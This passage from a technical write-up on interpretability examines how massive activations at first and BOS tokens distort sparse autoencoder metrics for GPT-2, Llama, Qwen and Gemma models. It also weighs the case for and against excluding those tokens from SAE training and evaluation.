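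Excluding special tokens may not remove the dominant direction, even in a model with a BOS token. Delisle and Tan excluded start, end and padding tokens when they evaluated Gemma Scope 2 SAEs for the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. At layers 7 and 13, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) outside the first principal component (PC1) was still about 2.1 to 2.2 times the total FVU. This ratio can't exceed 1/(1 − w₁), where w₁ is PC1's share of the variance, so PC1 accounted for more than half of it. For Llama Scope, the ratio was only 1.02 to 1.06.

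### Excluding the longest vectors

*Qwen-Scope* removes extremely long vectors from training "to stabilize the reconstruction objective". These vectors are most common in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, especially at the first token. The cutoff is unpublished, so Delisle and Tan tried 5, 10 and 20 times the median length on SAEs for Qwen3-8B. At layers 7 and 18, each cutoff removed about 0.8% of tokens. This is close to one token per 128-token text, so nearly all of the removed tokens were probably first tokens.

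The table gives the total FVU with and without those tokens, using a cutoff of 5 or 10 times the median.

| Layer | Active features | FVU, all tokens | FVU, longest vectors left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 50 | 1.02 | 0.24 |
| 7 | 100 | 1.10 | 0.21 |
| 18 | 50 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| 18 | 100 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| 30 | 50 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| 30 | 100 | 0.06 | 0.24 |

At layer 7, the SAE with 50 active features reconstructs activations worse over all tokens than the mean vector would. Excluding the tokens with the longest vectors, fewer than 1% of the total, it explains 76% of the variance. It has a lower fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) than the SAE with 100 active features on all tokens, but a higher one without those tokens.

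At layers 18 and 30, leaving out the longest vectors makes the SAEs look *worse*. If s is the share of the variance that the long vectors hold, then approximately

FVU_all = s × FVU_long + (1 − s) × FVU_ordinary

In early and middle layers, s is close to 1, so the FVU over all tokens almost entirely measures how well the SAE reconstructs the long vectors. With 50 active features, FVU_long is about 1.02 at layer 7, 0.22 at layer 18, and close to zero at layer 30. Excluding the long vectors raises the FVU whenever the SAE reconstructs them better than the ordinary ones.

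An SAE trained without first-token activations shouldn't reconstruct them almost perfectly. Perhaps the training filter didn't remove them at layer 30, where they are less extreme. In Delisle and Tan's test, a cutoff of 20 times the median removed no tokens at that layer, and the FVU stayed at 0.07. A filter based on vector length may therefore exclude first tokens at one layer and keep them at another.

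For the layer 7 SAE with 50 active features, we can also estimate how far the reconstruction turns the first vector, as for the filtered SAEs in GPT-2. About half of the error lies along PC1 and half outside it, so the turn is about 23 degrees if the reconstruction is too long along PC1, or 68 degrees if it's too short. Either could be enough to disturb an attention sink. Delisle and Tan report only the FVU for these SAEs, so the effect on the loss is unknown. But splicing in such an SAE and replacing the first token would probably increase the loss more than the FVU of 0.24 suggests.

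### Which features look important

Leaving out the first prediction can also change which features researchers study. They often rank an SAE's features by how much removing each one raises the loss, for example to trace how a model performs a task.

This happened in the GPT-2 test of how many of the top 50 features recur in another SAE. Delisle and Tan also ranked the features by KL divergence and repeated the test with bypass SAEs, using ten SAEs of each type.

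| SAE | Ranked by | Recurring, all predictions | Recurring, first position left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Loss | 5.5% | 70.0% |
| Standard | KL | 4.9% | 80.0% |
| Bypass | Loss | 65.4% | 65.7% |
| Bypass | KL | 77.0% | 77.1% |

Excluding the first position makes almost no difference for bypass SAEs, which don't have to reconstruct PC1. This suggests that the first position matters because of its massive activation, not because early predictions are unusual in general.

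Delisle and Tan also trained SAEs without the first position. When they ranked these SAEs' features by the loss over all predictions, 40% of the top 50 recurred, compared with 70% for standard SAEs ranked without the first position. The share was probably lower because these SAEs still have to reconstruct the first vector during the splice, and the unsuitable features they use for it affect the ranking.

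In the standard ranking, features that point partly along PC1 also displace features with smaller but more specific effects. When the PC1 features are excluded, the average loss increase from removing one of GPT-2's top 50 features falls from 0.097 to 0.013 nats. But the new top 50 is more useful for changing the model's behaviour. In one test, Delisle and Tan edited five features to try to switch the model's preferred verb between "is" and "are" after a change of subject. In GPT-2, edits using the new top 50 succeeded in 9% of cases, compared with none for the original top 50.

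### The case for leaving tokens out

In models with a BOS token, that token is always the same and has no text before it, so its vector at a given layer is identical in every text, and an SAE that reconstructs it well has memorized one vector. For similar reasons, Lieberum and colleagues left out the standard tokens that open the user's turn when they trained SAEs on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They argued that these tokens have much longer vectors and are the same in every document.

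A massive activation can also upset training. Lieberum and colleagues divide all vectors by one number, chosen so that the average squared length is 1. Suppose that one token in 1,024 had a squared length 2,000 times that of an ordinary token. Including it would almost triple the average:

(1,023 + 2,000) / 1,024 ≈ 2.95

Dividing by the larger number would shrink ordinary vectors, so their squared errors would count only a third as much relative to the penalty on active features. The SAE would then use fewer features at ordinary tokens unless the researchers also weakened the penalty.

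Including the token also uses up some of the SAE's features. In Llama-3.1-8B, Delisle and Tan found 62 features that point partly along PC1 and are active almost only at the BOS token. That is few, given that each SAE has 16,384 features. The effect on averages is more serious, as the total FVU for Qwen3-8B shows.

### The case against

The model still uses the vector, even if it carries no information about the text. When Delisle and Tan replaced PC1 in Llama-3.1-8B with its overall average, as they did in GPT-2, the loss rose from 2.60 to 4.61 nats. Using a separate average for each position avoided this increase, so Llama needs the component at the first token, but its value there can be the same for every text.

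An SAE that wasn't trained on the first token can't reconstruct that token's activation when an evaluator splices the SAE in at every position. For this reason, filtering long vectors out of the training data raised GPT-2's spliced loss by 1.2 nats. Leaving only the first prediction out of the average would hide part of this increase, but not the part at later tokens. If the evaluator keeps the first token's original activation, the result measures how well the model runs when reconstructions replace only the other tokens' activations.

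This matters little in GPT-2 and Llama, because a stored constant could replace the massive component. In Qwen-2.5-7B, replacing the first principal component with its average raised the loss from 2.58 to 8.44 nats. Using a separate average for each position prevented only part of the increase, because some massive activations occur at varying positions.

Keeping the original vectors at some tokens in the middle of a text can make the reported loss increase too low. Such a vector can contain a summary of the preceding words, free of reconstruction error, which the model can use at later tokens. An evaluator who leaves 2% of the vectors unchanged may therefore preserve information that the SAE would have lost. Keeping the original vector at a BOS token can't have this effect, because no text comes before it.

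Excluding these tokens also limits what researchers can study. Attention sinks depend on them, so an SAE trained without these tokens has no reliable features for explaining how a sink works.
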